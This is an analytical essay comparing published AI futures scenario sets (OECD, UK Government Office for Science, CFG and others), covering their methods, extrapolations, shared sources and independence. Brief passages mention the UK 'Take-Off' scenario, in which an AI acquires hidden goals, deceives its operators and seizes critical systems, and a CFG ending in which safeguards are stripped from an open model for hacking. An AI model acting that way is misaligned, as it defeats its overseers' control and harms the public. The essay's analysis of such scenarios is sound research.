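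The main scenarios also assume that the abilities keep improving at roughly their present rates relative to each other. Eight variants relax this assumption or push a scenario further. In "Digital-Only AI", for instance, AI has strong reasoning but very limited physical abilities. Someone who compares only the four main scenarios with another set could miss a match with one of the variants.

Each of the four main scenarios has a historical parallel. Airliners stopped getting faster after about 1960, the discovery of antibiotics slowed, computer chips kept doubling in power, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell at an increasing rate. These cases show that a technology can follow any of the four paths, but they give no reason to expect one path over another for AI.

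The extrapolations behind the scenarios are explicit enough to reproduce. For software tasks, they start from a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes that doubles every seven months. "Progress Stalls" caps the horizon at twice its starting value. In the other scenarios, each doubling takes k times as long as the one before, with k = 1.3 if progress slows, 1 if it continues and 0.9 if it accelerates. If the first doubling takes d months, n doublings take

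d × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)

months, or simply d × n when k = 1. Between October 2025 and the middle of 2030 there are 56 months. That is enough for between four and five doublings if progress slows, eight if it continues and about 15 if it accelerates.

When k is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into d/(1 − k) months, so with the accelerating values the time horizon would become infinite after 70 months. This is a reason to treat the formula as an illustration, as Hobbs and colleagues do. They call the 10% speed-up "relatively arbitrary" and stop extrapolating at tasks of one month. By their calculation, the accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, and in 2034 if it were 3% faster. Whether the scenario arrives before 2030 therefore depends heavily on the choice of 10%.

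Readers also need to check whether task lengths are in calendar time or working time. The one-month limit is 43,830 minutes, a calendar month of 24-hour days, but a full-time worker puts in only about 167 hours a month. The paper lists software tasks of 24 days for "Progress Continues", which matches eight doublings of 137 minutes only if a day has 24 hours. Those tasks would take a person about 585 hours, or three and a half months of full-time work. Anyone who compares them with another set's "month-long tasks" without converting the units will underestimate their length.

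In the interviews, the experts expected performance by 2030 that fits only the two middle scenarios, "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues". Some also found a stall or an acceleration plausible.

### Crossing two axes

The simplest grid uses two uncertainties with two outcomes each, which gives four scenarios. The World Economic Forum's scenarios for jobs combine the pace of AI progress with how well workers' skills keep up. Such a grid is easy to explain and remember, but every other factor has to be treated as a consequence of those two or as a background detail, so a change in who controls AI, for example, can't add a fifth scenario.

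The grid also gives all four combinations equal space, even when the axes are related. Suppose fast progress makes training out of date before workers finish it. Fast AI with well-prepared workers would then be harder to achieve than the other combinations, but it would still fill a quarter of the grid. A consistency check might remove that combination, but few people who draw a four-box grid want to leave a box empty.

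CFG's *The future of AI* also introduces its scenarios with two variables, the speed of AI progress (fast or gradual) and control of advanced AI (a single actor or several competing ones). The nine yes-or-no questions came first, and the two variables help readers navigate the resulting scenarios, so this is not a true two-axis set. The variables give only four combinations, so at least two of the five scenarios must share one.

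Each of the five scenarios then splits into two endings. In "Plateau", the split comes in 2027, when one company attempts an enormous training run. If the run disappoints, AI becomes an everyday tool. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar open model and a wave of cybercrime follows. Neither of the two variables describes the difference between these two endings.

Expert feedback changed the endings too. CFG had assumed that a race between states to build advanced AI would lead to acute conflict. After reviewers suggested that a long standoff was also possible, CFG wrote an ending for each outcome. A set can therefore include a scenario because a reviewer argued for it late in the process, and readers can't tell this from the axes alone.

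### Deriving scenarios from an economic model

Writers of narrative scenarios often add numbers after deciding on the story. CFG gave each scenario a growth rate for the computing power used in the largest AI training run, starting at 2.5 times a year in "Plateau" and 3.5 times a year in its takeoff scenario. It chose the rates to fit the narratives, so the graphs illustrate the stories but are not independent evidence for them.

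To build scenarios with a calibrated economic model, economists write down equations, set their parameters to match existing data, and then change a few inputs to produce each scenario. "Calibrated" here means fitted to data, whereas in forecasting it means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, used such a model for three scenarios in September 2026.

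The simplest model of this type needs three inputs. Let s be the share of the economy's costs that goes on tasks AI can do, a the proportion of those tasks for which firms actually use AI, and c the fraction by which AI cuts their cost. For small changes, the gain in productivity is roughly

s × a × c.

Suppose AI can do tasks that account for 30% of costs, firms use it for half of those tasks, and it cuts their cost by 20%. Multiplying the three numbers gives a productivity gain of 3%. If the inputs are instead 60%, 80% and 40%, the gain is about 19%, though the formula becomes less accurate as the changes grow. A sceptic and an enthusiast can use this formula to find out which of the three inputs they disagree about, which is harder to do by comparing two narratives.

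A full model also forces the writer to make income and spending consistent. If companies replace half their staff, the writer must specify who will buy what they produce. Narrative writers can handle this well too. In the 2026 scenario "Transformation Economy", unemployment and falling wages reduce demand and cancel out almost all the expected growth. But readers can't use a narrative to test how large the effect would be. The Government Office for Science lists the link between automation and growth among its key uncertainties and says that more modelling is under way.

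The equations rule out some futures, just as an excluded pair does. If a model assumes that displaced workers find new jobs immediately, no choice of inputs will produce mass unemployment. Scenarios from one model share all such assumptions, so their agreement has the weakness that Orzack and Sober saw in Levins's models. The model's parameters are also fitted to data from economies without very capable AI, so they may be wrong when machines can do most office work.

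### Writing one path forward

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* chronologically rather than building it from a grid or an equation. Its writers started from the present, described the next period, asked what would follow and continued to the end, then discarded the draft and started again. After finishing the story, they wrote a second, more hopeful ending that branches off late in the plot. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people.

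Writers who work forward from the present have to explain how each development leads to the next. The 2023 UK team fixed the outcomes for 2030 first and then had to explain how the world could reach them. That procedure guarantees a spread of endings, but it makes it easier to invent a convenient event to reach a required ending. *AI 2027* had no required ending in its first version, though its writers' expectations still affected every step.

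Adding detail to a scenario makes the whole path improbable. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the complete story has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Writers can choose the most likely event at every step and still be wrong somewhere. An early mistake matters more than a late one because everything after it depends on it. But a dated path lets readers discover mistakes within months, which they can't do with a description of 2030 alone.

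CFG combined the two approaches by writing its scenarios year by year within a structure it had already chosen. Scenarios with similar beginnings share the same opening text until an event separates them, so they agree about the early years only because the text is copied. This does no harm in a single set, as long as nobody counts the shared opening as several separate forecasts.

### Leaving out the government's response

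GO-Science wrote its scenarios "policy off", meaning that the UK government introduces no new AI policies in them. This lets officials test a proposed policy in each scenario, which they couldn't do cleanly if the scenario already contained a similar one. The 2026 update keeps this rule. Other governments can still act, and in "Augmented Growth" a group of allied countries agrees on safety standards.

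The scenarios therefore assume that the UK does not respond, though the 2023 team called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. If unemployment rises less than a scenario describes, the writers may have misjudged AI, or a British policy may have worked. Anyone who later compares the scenarios with events will have to separate errors about AI from the effects of policy. This is easier when checking the speed of AI progress, over which the UK has limited influence, than when checking British jobs or public services.

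In 2023 the team also left out largely benign scenarios. Most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require policy intervention, which the rules excluded. All five scenarios are therefore difficult for policymakers by design, so they aren't evidence that difficulty is likely. The 2026 team added "Augmented Growth" partly to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

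Other sets treat policy differently. Hobbs and colleagues allow for governments slowing or speeding up AI progress, deliberately or by accident, in any of their four scenarios. One of CFG's nine yes-or-no questions is whether there is a binding international agreement. Two scenarios called "slow progress" can therefore have quite different causes. A later breakthrough could restart progress if AI slowed because the technology reached a limit, but it might change much less if a treaty caused the slowdown.

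### Giving or withholding likelihoods

The three institutions that don't give likelihoods have different reasons. The Government Office for Science argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty. Hobbs and colleagues judge the evidence too uncertain to support likelihoods. CFG considered including them but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it.

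Institutions have good reasons to withhold probabilities for their scenarios. If an institution labels one scenario 60% likely, readers may treat it as the forecast and ignore the others, which defeats the purpose of writing several. Experts who disagree widely would also have to reduce their differing estimates to one number.

But officials need a rough idea of likelihood when money is limited. Suppose a precaution costs £10 million and prevents £100 million of damage, but only if AI progress takes off. On average, it saves more than it costs if the chance of a takeoff is above 10%. Officials who know only that a takeoff is plausible can't tell whether its chance is that high. They still have to decide, so they will use a probability of their own, perhaps without noticing. The OECD's experts had views about which outcomes to expect, and a range of their estimates would have been more useful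 here than four scenarios not ranked by likelihood.

Scenarios can be given likelihoods that add up to 100% only if they don't overlap and together cover everything that could happen. The UK scenarios overlap, and the real future could move from one to another. The OECD's scenarios don't cover every possibility.

Each uncertain detail added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario specifies six independent outcomes, each with a 60% chance, all six will occur together only about 5% of the time. Someone who gives "Slow Burn" a 30% chance must therefore mean a broad family of futures with slow progress, including some without the scenario's 2028 market correction or populist campaigns against AI. It makes more sense to assign probabilities to such families, with boundaries that anyone can check, and to use the detailed stories as examples.

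The appliedAI Institute, a German nonprofit, gives likelihoods for its scenarios. Readers can therefore criticise its judgement now and score its forecasts later, provided the scenarios have clear boundaries. Likelihoods also make it easier to see where institutions disagree. If one gives slow progress a 10% chance and another gives it 50%, readers can ask what evidence explains the difference.

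## The scenario sets compared side by side

Institutions give their scenarios different names, scales and end dates, so a comparison starts with a list of variables that apply to every set. A researcher then codes each scenario by assigning it a category, such as "low adoption", for each variable. Scenarios with similar codes form a family. Families found in only one set are worth listing separately because they show where institutions made different choices.

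The comparison below uses six variables: how capable AI is by 2030, how long a task it can complete on its own, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces, who controls the leading systems, and what policies the writers assumed.

### Coding a scenario

The OECD and UK sets both score capability from 1 to 5, but the same score means different things in each. On the OECD's scale, 5 is roughly human level, and a 3 for language describes AI in late 2024. The Government Office for Science set the ends of the UK scale at the lowest and highest outcomes it found plausible for 2030, so a 3 there describes AI that matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. Coders therefore need to compare the descriptions that define the scores.

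Comparisons between the sets also need to allow for their different end dates. The scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) end in 2029, while the OECD's end in mid-2030. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold in a year, so predicting a given length for 2029 is more ambitious than predicting it for 2030.

Some sets leave a variable open. Hobbs and colleagues describe capability in detail but don't specify job losses in any scenario. Recording this as "no job losses" would create a false disagreement with the UK set.

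Matching scenarios by plot can give a different result from matching them by code. The 2023 UK set included "AI Wild West", which scored 3 for capability. Its successor, "Open Frontier", keeps the theme of powerful models that almost anyone can get, but scores 1. The plots are similar, but one scenario assumes that progress continues and the other that it slows. Codes can also differ within a single document, as with "Slow Burn", which scores 3 for distribution and access in its main description and 2 in an annex.

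A second coder can show how much of the result depends on the first. Suppose two people sort 20 scenarios into four equally common families and agree on 15. They would agree on about five by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between coders, corrects for this:

κ = (0.75 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.67

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. But a high kappa shows only that both people applied the categories in the same way, and the categories may still be badly chosen.

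### Archetypes, and the categories coders bring

Futures researchers have long sorted scenarios into recurring types called archetypes. Jim Dator of the University of Hawaii proposed four: continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. In a discipline scenario, society accepts limits to protect something it values. Sorting AI scenarios by speed hides the discipline type, because a slowdown caused by a treaty and one caused by researchers running out of ideas both count as "progress slows".

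*Scenario Archetypes* (Hunt et al., 2012) sorts more than 160 published scenarios into six types that the Global Scenario Group, a team of sustainability researchers, proposed in 1997. It concludes that the themes of these seemingly different scenarios converge.

Critics can reply that the convergence may come from the coding scheme, because a coder with six categories and none for misfits will put every scenario in one of the six. In *The Six Scenario Archetypes Framework* (2020), Fergnani and Song instead derived their categories from 140 science fiction films and also arrived at six types, but different ones. This method depends less on an earlier scheme, though film-makers have their own reasons to prefer certain futures, and the researchers still had to decide which plots belonged together.

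The same objection applies to families of AI scenarios. "Open Frontier" belongs with "Slow Burn" if scenarios are grouped by speed, but its plot is closer to one ending of CFG's "The Plateau", in which a powerful open model leads to a wave of cyberattacks. A useful check would be to remove the titles and ask people to group the scenarios without giving them any categories. If they grouped the scenarios by who controls AI, the families based on speed would partly reflect the choices of whoever made the comparison.

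### The comparison

The rows run roughly from lowest to highest capability. "Open" means the set's design doesn't fix the answer. The numbers in brackets are UK scores, and for control a 5 means many companies and countries compete. The table covers two of CFG's five scenarios, "The Plateau" and "Big AI", using the full narratives in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). The two endings of "The Plateau" have separate rows because AI becomes much more capable in one of them.

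| Scenario | Capability | Length of tasks | Adoption | Job losses | Control of leading AI | Assumed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls (OECD) | About the 2025 level | Hours | Still spreading | Open | Open | Open |
| The Plateau, ending A (CFG) | Modest gains after 2026 | Loses track of long tasks | Wide but gradual | Open | Large firms, with good open models | Voluntary biosecurity framework |
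| Progress Slows (OECD) | Useful assistant | Hours to days | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Slow Burn (UK) | Well above 2026, below people on key abilities | Days | Limited (1) | Limited (1) | Narrow US lead (3) | No new UK policy |
| Open Frontier (UK) | As in Slow Burn | Days | Moderate (3) | Considerable (3) | Many rivals (5) | No new UK policy |
| The Plateau, ending B (CFG) | Much more reliable agents | Longer, no figure | Wide, then a backlash | Open | Open model rivals the leader | Late bans on releasing large open models |
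| Big AI (CFG) | Highly capable agents that need oversight | Complex workflows, no figure | Part of daily life | Open | A few US firms | Limits on open models |
| Progress Continues (OECD) | Many professional digital tasks | About a month | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Augmented Growth (UK) | Average person at most cognitive tasks | A month or longer | High (4) | Low (2) | Several US firms (3) | No new UK policy |
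| Transformation Economy (UK) | As in Augmented Growth | A month or longer | Very high (5) | High (4) | Two US firms (1) | No new UK policy |
| Progress Accelerates (OECD) | Human level or above at most cognitive abilities | Any length | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Take-Off (UK) | Above experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | Any length | High (4) | Very high (5) | US public-private partnership (2) | No new UK policy |
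| Two slower futures (World Economic Forum) | Slower progress | Open | Open | Depend on workers' skills | Open | Open |
| Two faster futures (World Economic Forum) | Faster progress | Open | Open | Depend on workers' skills | Open | Open |

The scenarios form four families by capability, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The World Economic Forum's two speeds don't fit this division. Its slower futures could be a stall or a slowdown, so a coder who assigned them to either family would be adding a judgement that the Forum didn't make.

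The OECD and CFG sets include a scenario in which AI progress stalls, but the UK set doesn't. Only the OECD set has separate variants for uneven abilities, such as "Forgetful AI", in which systems are creative but struggle to learn anything new after training. Among the scenarios in the table, only "Augmented Growth" combines very capable AI with shared safety standards and stable employment. The Forum's set is the only one that uses workers' skills as a main axis.

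The scenario sets agree most closely on capability in the middle and upper families. In "Progress Continues" and the two middle UK scenarios, people give AI general directions and it works independently within them. For the fastest scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues and the Government Office for Science both write that robots handle "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles". Two teams are unlikely to have chosen the same words independently, so this match is weak evidence that they reached the same judgement independently.

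The sets also agree that companies keep building applications for existing AI when progress falters. This happens in the OECD's stall, both slow UK scenarios and the first ending of "The Plateau", even though AI companies lose value in the last three. Applications keep spreading for similar reasons in each scenario: companies turn from building larger models to selling products, and cheap or open models remain available.

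The sets differ on who gains from a slowdown. In "The Plateau", European countries raise their investment and one of their companies nearly catches up with the American and Chinese leaders. In "Slow Burn", China gains the advantage, as it has more energy and manufacturing capacity. A British or European official could reach quite different conclusions about where to invest, depending on which set they relied on.

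### Different futures under similar labels

The level of AI capability in "Progress stalls" depends on when the stall begins. In the OECD's version, AI in 2030 completes software tasks of about four hours with a 50% success rate. The Government Office for Science cites a horizon of 12 hours for February 2026, when the OECD paper came out. On this measure, AI had already passed the OECD's lowest scenario by then. The UK set may therefore lack a stall more because of newer evidence than because of a different view of AI, although a stall could still have begun from the higher level of 2026.

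The slowdowns also begin at different times, after 2025 in the OECD's "Progress Slows" and after 2028 in the UK version. The UK's slow trajectory describes tasks that take people days, but a horizon of 12 hours that doubled every seven months from February 2026 would reach about 350 hours, or two months of full-time work, by the end of 2028.

The two UK statements may still fit together if "days" refers to work that AI completes reliably. Hobbs and colleagues report that GPT-5 could complete 26-minute software tasks with 80% success, about a fifth of the task length it could handle with 50% success. At the same ratio, 350 hours would become roughly 70 hours, or nearly nine working days. The UK document gives no success rate, so this is only one possible reading.

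Reliability also matters for "progress continues". Both texts describe AI as reliable and able to complete tasks of about a month (roughly a month in the OECD text, a month or longer in the UK text), but the task length depends on how often AI has to succeed. The OECD's figure of 24 days for software is for 50% success and counts 24-hour days, so it equals about three and a half months of full-time work. If the task length for 80% success doubled at the same rate, it would grow from 26 minutes to about 111 hours by the middle of 2030, which is less than three weeks of full-time work.

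Task length varies by subject as well. In "Progress Slows", the OECD extrapolates task lengths of more than a month for answering scientific questions, two days for software and one hour for navigating websites. The scenario could look like a breakthrough or a disappointment, depending on which figure a coder took as its task length.

The fastest scenarios, "Take-Off" and "Progress Accelerates", describe AI with equally broad abilities. Only "Take-Off" also assumes that the leading AI has acquired hidden goals during training, deceives its operators and controls critical systems. If both sets treat human-level AI by 2030 as plausible, their agreement about capability does not support the claim that such AI would escape control.

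The control scores also need care, because the UK scale combines the number of developers with prices, public access and the strength of open models. "Transformation Economy" scores 1 because two US companies dominate, while "Take-Off" scores 2, although a single partnership between companies and the US government controls the most advanced systems. Researchers studying monopoly power should therefore code the scenario descriptions instead of using the scores.

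Adoption generally rises with capability in the UK set. The Government Office for Science assumes this because more reliable AI has more uses and is trusted more, though it says the link may not hold. The OECD text says rapid progress could coincide with slower adoption and declining public acceptance. The two sets together therefore don't support the claim that better AI will spread faster.

In these scenarios, employment depends more on how companies use AI than on how many of them use it. "Augmented Growth" and "Take-Off" both score 4 for adoption. Displacement is low in "Augmented Growth", where people review AI's work and most firms use it to produce more. It is very high in "Take-Off", where most firms use AI to replace staff who can do their jobs remotely.

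### Findings that recur in every scenario

A finding that holds in every scenario is safer to rely on than one that holds in a few only if the writers left open the possibility that it would fail.

The Government Office for Science presents seven key findings as themes that recur across most or all of its scenarios. Three follow largely from the ends of its scales:

- AI capabilities increase, because even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than in 2026.
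- Adoption continues to increase, because the lowest adoption score still means widespread use.
- Global competition continues, because even the highest cooperation score includes strategic rivalry.

Those limits may well be sensible, since experts had reasons to doubt that AI use would shrink or that the US and China would stop competing. But they made each judgement once, when they set the scale, so repeating it in five scenarios adds no further evidence.

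Another three findings are mainly about what AI could do: bring widespread benefits, cause serious harm and displace many workers. One dramatic scenario is enough to support a claim that something could happen, so finding the same claim in other scenario sets adds little support.

The remaining finding is that a few companies will continue to dominate frontier AI. The writers let this vary, and it does not hold in "Open Frontier", which makes it a better test than a finding that no scenario could contradict. But dominance in four scenarios out of five would not mean an 80% chance, because the fraction depends on how many scenarios of each kind the writers chose to include.

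The case for a concentrated market rests on evidence outside the scenarios. The largest training runs may cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and Nvidia had 92% of the market for graphics processors, the main chips for AI. But open models were only about three months behind closed ones, which is evidence against concentration.

The finding of a concentrated market is even weaker across sets, because several scenarios don't predict one. A few US firms dominate in CFG's "Big AI", but in "The Plateau" many communities adapt and run their own models. The OECD scenarios don't specify how many companies lead.

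Repeated wording can also make one judgement look like several. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" use almost the same sentences to describe office workers who manage several AI agents and check on them periodically. In both "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", only half of displaced workers find new jobs, although economic growth is weak in the first and rapid in the second. Rapid growth might create more jobs for displaced workers, so using the same figure in both requires an assumption that the text doesn't explain.

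Both the UK and CFG sets link open models to serious misuse. In "Open Frontier", attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. In the second ending of "The Plateau", a group removes the safeguards from an open model, and criminals use the resulting versions for automated hacking. The link is plausible because anyone who can download a model can retrain it. But CFG had ruled out the alternative in advance, and the UK team listed lower security among the expected effects of wider access, so the agreement between the sets adds little support for the link.

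People who use a scenario set can introduce an assumption shared by all its scenarios, even if the set's writers avoided it. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for health policy, it treated high AI capability as a baseline and kept only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". That was a reasonable way to study the pressures of advanced AI, but a policy that works in all three scenarios may still fail if AI progresses slowly.

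### Futures missing from the comparison

Any small set of scenarios leaves out most combinations of scores. Two five-point scales give 25 possible pairs, for example, and five scenarios can include at most five of them. A gap matters only if the missing future is plausible and would change what someone should do.

One such future has very capable AI that few organisations use. The OECD and UK documents mention this possibility, but neither develops it into a full scenario. Suppose AI could do most office work by 2030, but insurers refused to cover its mistakes and courts held managers personally responsible. Governments would then face a sudden wave of adoption when the rules changed. None of the slow scenarios prepares governments for this, because in those scenarios the technology still has to improve.

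The table also has no scenario in which people use less AI in 2030 than in 2026. The UK scales rule it out, and the OECD's stall scenario assumes that existing systems keep spreading. Yet a major accident, much higher prices or a long interruption in chip supply could reduce use even if the best models got no worse. An organisation that had already dismissed the staff who used to do the work would struggle with such a reversal.

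China does not clearly lead the development of frontier AI by 2030 in any of the coded scenarios. The closest is "Open Frontier", where Chinese systems are the standard choice outside the US and Europe. The Government Office for Science says that slower progress could allow China to overtake the US, but mainly discusses this as a development towards 2040. Whether it happens by 2030 or by 2040 could make a large difference to countries whose security policy depends on American technology.

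Perhaps the most important omission for Britain is a loss of access to foreign AI. The UK scenarios with higher adoption assume that the country keeps access to the leading models. In "Take-Off", it receives them months late, and tighter American restrictions appear only as a possibility after 2030. A cut-off before then would leave Britain with much weaker AI than the very capable systems abroad. Hospitals and businesses that relied on the foreign systems would have to replace them at short notice, whether frontier progress was fast or slow.

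One way to look for more gaps of this kind is to reverse an assumption the sets share. The UK guidance recommends a similar exercise, in which officials ask what would happen if a trend they expect to continue did not. Its example is large technology companies losing their place at the frontier. Asking what would happen if access to American models ended would add a sixth scenario to the UK's five.

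## How independent the scenario sets are

The OECD and UK teams use the same words to describe robots in their fastest scenarios. This is less surprising given that the UK's Government Office for Science cites the OECD paper and thanks its first-listed author, Hamish Hobbs, as one of the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the UK scenarios.

The wording also matches in the slower scenarios. In the OECD's "Progress Slows", AI deals with "people or services on behalf of the user", and in the UK's slow trajectory it deals with "people or services on users' behalf". In "Progress Continues", AI works "within these bounds towards a given objective", and in the UK's middle trajectory it works "within those bounds towards a given objective". The UK team may have taken these phrases from the OECD paper, or both teams may have taken them from a third text. Either way, the teams did not describe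 these levels of capability independently.

The sets agreed most closely on capability in the middle and upper families, but the shared descriptions there are better treated as one description that a second team examined and kept. That review still lends the descriptions some support, because the UK team held workshops with 13 government bodies and consulted 16 outside experts, any of whom could have objected. But a team that starts from an existing text needs a reason only for its changes. The UK team's departures from the OECD paper, such as leaving out a stall and giving the AI in "Take-Off" hidden goals, are therefore better evidence of its own judgement than the passages it kept.

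### Who advised whom

Hobbs also contributed to a third set. He and Dexter Docherty, the OECD paper's second author, gave feedback on CFG's scenarios, which came out before their own. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, advised both CFG and the UK team.

Two more of the UK's 16 experts have links to other scenario sets. Francesca Rossi of IBM co-chairs the OECD's expert group on AI futures, whose members commented on the OECD paper. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, co-wrote the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, which appeared three months after the UK's. Korinek's involvement in both sets need not have made them alike, because the Institute derived its scenarios from an economic model, while the UK team combined scores on six uncertainties.

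The British government contributed to both 2026 sets. A member of the AI Security Institute, the UK body that tests advanced AI systems, worked on the UK project team. Jonas Sandbrink of the same institute advised Hobbs and colleagues, who also thank the UK's delegation to the OECD for its comments. Sandbrink co-wrote a study of the limits of current AI that the UK team cites when it discusses whether human-level AI could arrive before 2030.

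The scenario sets are also linked through the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI's capabilities and risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio and members of the report's writing team advised the OECD team. The OECD says its scenarios then fed into the report's 2026 edition, which the UK team cites. Someone who found similar views in all three documents could easily count them as three independent opinions, although each team had drawn on at least one of the others.

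CFG's contacts were mostly with other scenario writers. Its advisers included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. CFG also joined the AI Scenarios Network, an informal group whose members met regularly to criticise each other's scenarios. This criticism can remove mistakes, but it also gives members a shared idea of which futures are worth writing about.

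CFG kept people with direct industry ties out of its expert group to protect it from commercial interests, while the UK team consulted Shane Legg of Google DeepMind as well as Rossi. Excluding industry does not by itself make a scenario set an independent source, because a panel with no company employees may still have read the same forecasts as every other panel.

### The overlaps in one table

The table covers the three scenario sets and a review of forecasts, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND. The review assesses methods for predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It also makes an explicit claim about independence. In the table, a dash means that the acknowledgements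 record no link.

| Shared element | CFG | Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | Government Office for Science | Sarma and colleagues (RAND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamish Hobbs | Gave feedback | First-listed author | Reviewed or advised | – |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Gave feedback | – | Reviewed or advised | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Gave feedback | – | – | Gave feedback |
| AI Security Institute | – | Staff member advised | Staff member on project team | – |
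| METR data | Research-task benchmark | Time horizons | Time horizons | Time horizons |
| Epoch AI data | Training compute and its limits | Training compute, data and model size | Training compute, data and efficiency | Training compute |
| Forecasting models | *AI 2027*'s compute forecast | Own extrapolation from METR's trend | Several sources and expert judgement | Reviews the main compute-based models |
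| Earlier scenarios | UK's 2023 set, as support for its method | Authors had advised CFG | Own 2023 set and the OECD paper | *AI 2027*, as one view among several |

METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, are the only data sources in the table that all four teams use. The people involved vary more between teams. Only two of the UK's 16 outside experts, Hobbs and Ó hÉigeartaigh, appear among CFG's advisers.

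The table probably understates how much the teams share. Acknowledgements list people who helped, but not a blog post that everyone on a team had read. Sarma and colleagues note that most writing on AGI forecasts appears in blogs, forums and similar places. An institution that thanks every adviser will also look less independent than one that thanks nobody, but that is not a good reason to trust the second one more.

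### Shared reviewers and shared data

An outside reviewer is usually a weaker source of dependence than a shared dataset. A reviewer comments on a draft, and the authors can ignore the comments. If the same reviewer reads two drafts and spots a different mistake in each, the two sets may even end up with fewer errors in common. But a fault in a dataset reaches everyone who uses the data, without any of them having to agree with anyone.

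Estimates of the growth in computing power show how one dataset can look like several. Hobbs and colleagues write that the computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. The Government Office for Science puts the growth at more than 400% a year, which taken literally means more than a fivefold increase. Sarma and colleagues give a range of four to six times. All three figures come from researchers at Epoch AI, but because they differ, a reader could mistake them for separate measurements that roughly confirm each other.

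Some shared faults would do more damage than others. The 30% correction that METR estimated for noisy task lengths would set the trend back by about half a doubling, or less than four months if horizons double every seven months. Every team that extrapolated the trend would be wrong in the same direction, but an error that small would affect few policies for 2030.

A mistake about which tasks the data represent would matter far more. The 40- to 100-fold gap between METR's horizons for software and for visual computer use is five to seven doublings, or three to four years at the same rate. If ordinary office work resembles visual computer use, every forecast that applied the software trend to it would be years too early. The two 2026 teams are partly protected against this mistake because the OECD team extrapolated several kinds of task separately and the UK team didn't rely on any single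 benchmark.

Scenarios also take numbers from forecasts. To describe how far AI can automate AI research, CFG used METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research tasks on which a strong reference solution scores 1. The best system of 2024 scored 0.75. CFG gave its takeoff scenario a score of 1.21 for the end of 2025. This is the same as the median prediction on Metaculus, a forecasting website, which CFG cites as a baseline. Because the Metaculus forecast was one of the sources for CFG's score, the match between them is not independent evidence for the forecast.

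CFG similarly used *AI 2027*'s compute forecast, generally as an upper limit. For its takeoff scenario, CFG chose a growth rate of 3.5 times a year, just above *AI 2027*'s rate of 3.4 for the leading company. The two projects therefore don't provide separate evidence about how fast computing power can grow.

The shared view may still be right, since experts who study good evidence carefully should reach similar conclusions. That many people find METR's measurements useful is no reason to distrust them. One way to tell whether agreement comes from good evidence or shared habits is to check whether the experts still agree where evidence is scarce. The scenario sets disagree there, for example about whether Europe or China would gain from a slowdown. This is consistent with their agreement on capability following the evidence. It is also consistent with copying, because the OECD paper contains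 little about who gains from a slowdown, so the UK team had little to copy on that question.

### Did three forecasting methods move separately?

Sarma and colleagues argue that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and that this consistency across "independent methods strengthens the signal". They rate the shift as a highly robust signal, a rating meant to reflect consistency and independence. Later in the review, they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, "which can lead to correlated errors".

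The shifts were large. In a 2022 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In a survey a year later, that date was 2047. The Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Ajeya Cotra's influential model, which compares the computing power available for AI with estimates of what the human brain uses, gave a median of around 2050 in 2020. Newer analyses that use recent data in models of this type give a date of around 2030.

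Some evidence suggests that the methods' forecasts changed separately. On 2 August 2022, Cotra published an update that moved her forecast earlier. The survey results with a median of 2060 came out the next day. ChatGPT was released that November, so Cotra was not reacting to it, and she changed her mind before the surveyed researchers changed theirs. Compute-based models also have their own inputs, such as hardware costs and algorithmic efficiency, which can change even when no company releases a new model.

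Other evidence also suggests a common cause. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets often move quickly towards earlier dates after major model releases. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys, so the researchers' 13-year shift may well have been a reaction to the same products. Compute-based models also depend on personal judgement, since someone has to decide which parameters to revise. Cotra called her update one of her "personal AI timelines".

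If GPT-4 was better than people expected, then researchers, forecasters and modellers should all have changed their AGI dates. But because they were all reacting to the same surprise, their agreement makes it more certain that the progress was real, without giving us three separate reasons to expect AGI soon. If the three methods' errors had an illustrative correlation of 0.6, the methods together would provide only as much information as about 1.4 independent sources.

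The researchers answered the survey in 2023, although the article reporting their answers appeared in 2025. The survey therefore also can't support the part of the Metaculus forecast's shift that happened between 2024 and 2026.

Agreement about direction is also fairly weak. If each method were equally likely to move earlier or later, three independent methods would all move earlier one time in eight by chance. The methods' actual dates still differ by up to 17 years, partly because they define the target differently. Metaculus needs criteria that someone can check, and these are easier to meet than the survey's "every task". In the same survey, the median answer for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than the median for the question about tasks.

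The Metaculus forecast of 2033 already includes whatever its users learned from recent models, so a reader who moves that date earlier because forecasts have been getting earlier counts the same news twice. The past shift would justify a further change only if forecasters regularly react too slowly, which needs its own evidence.

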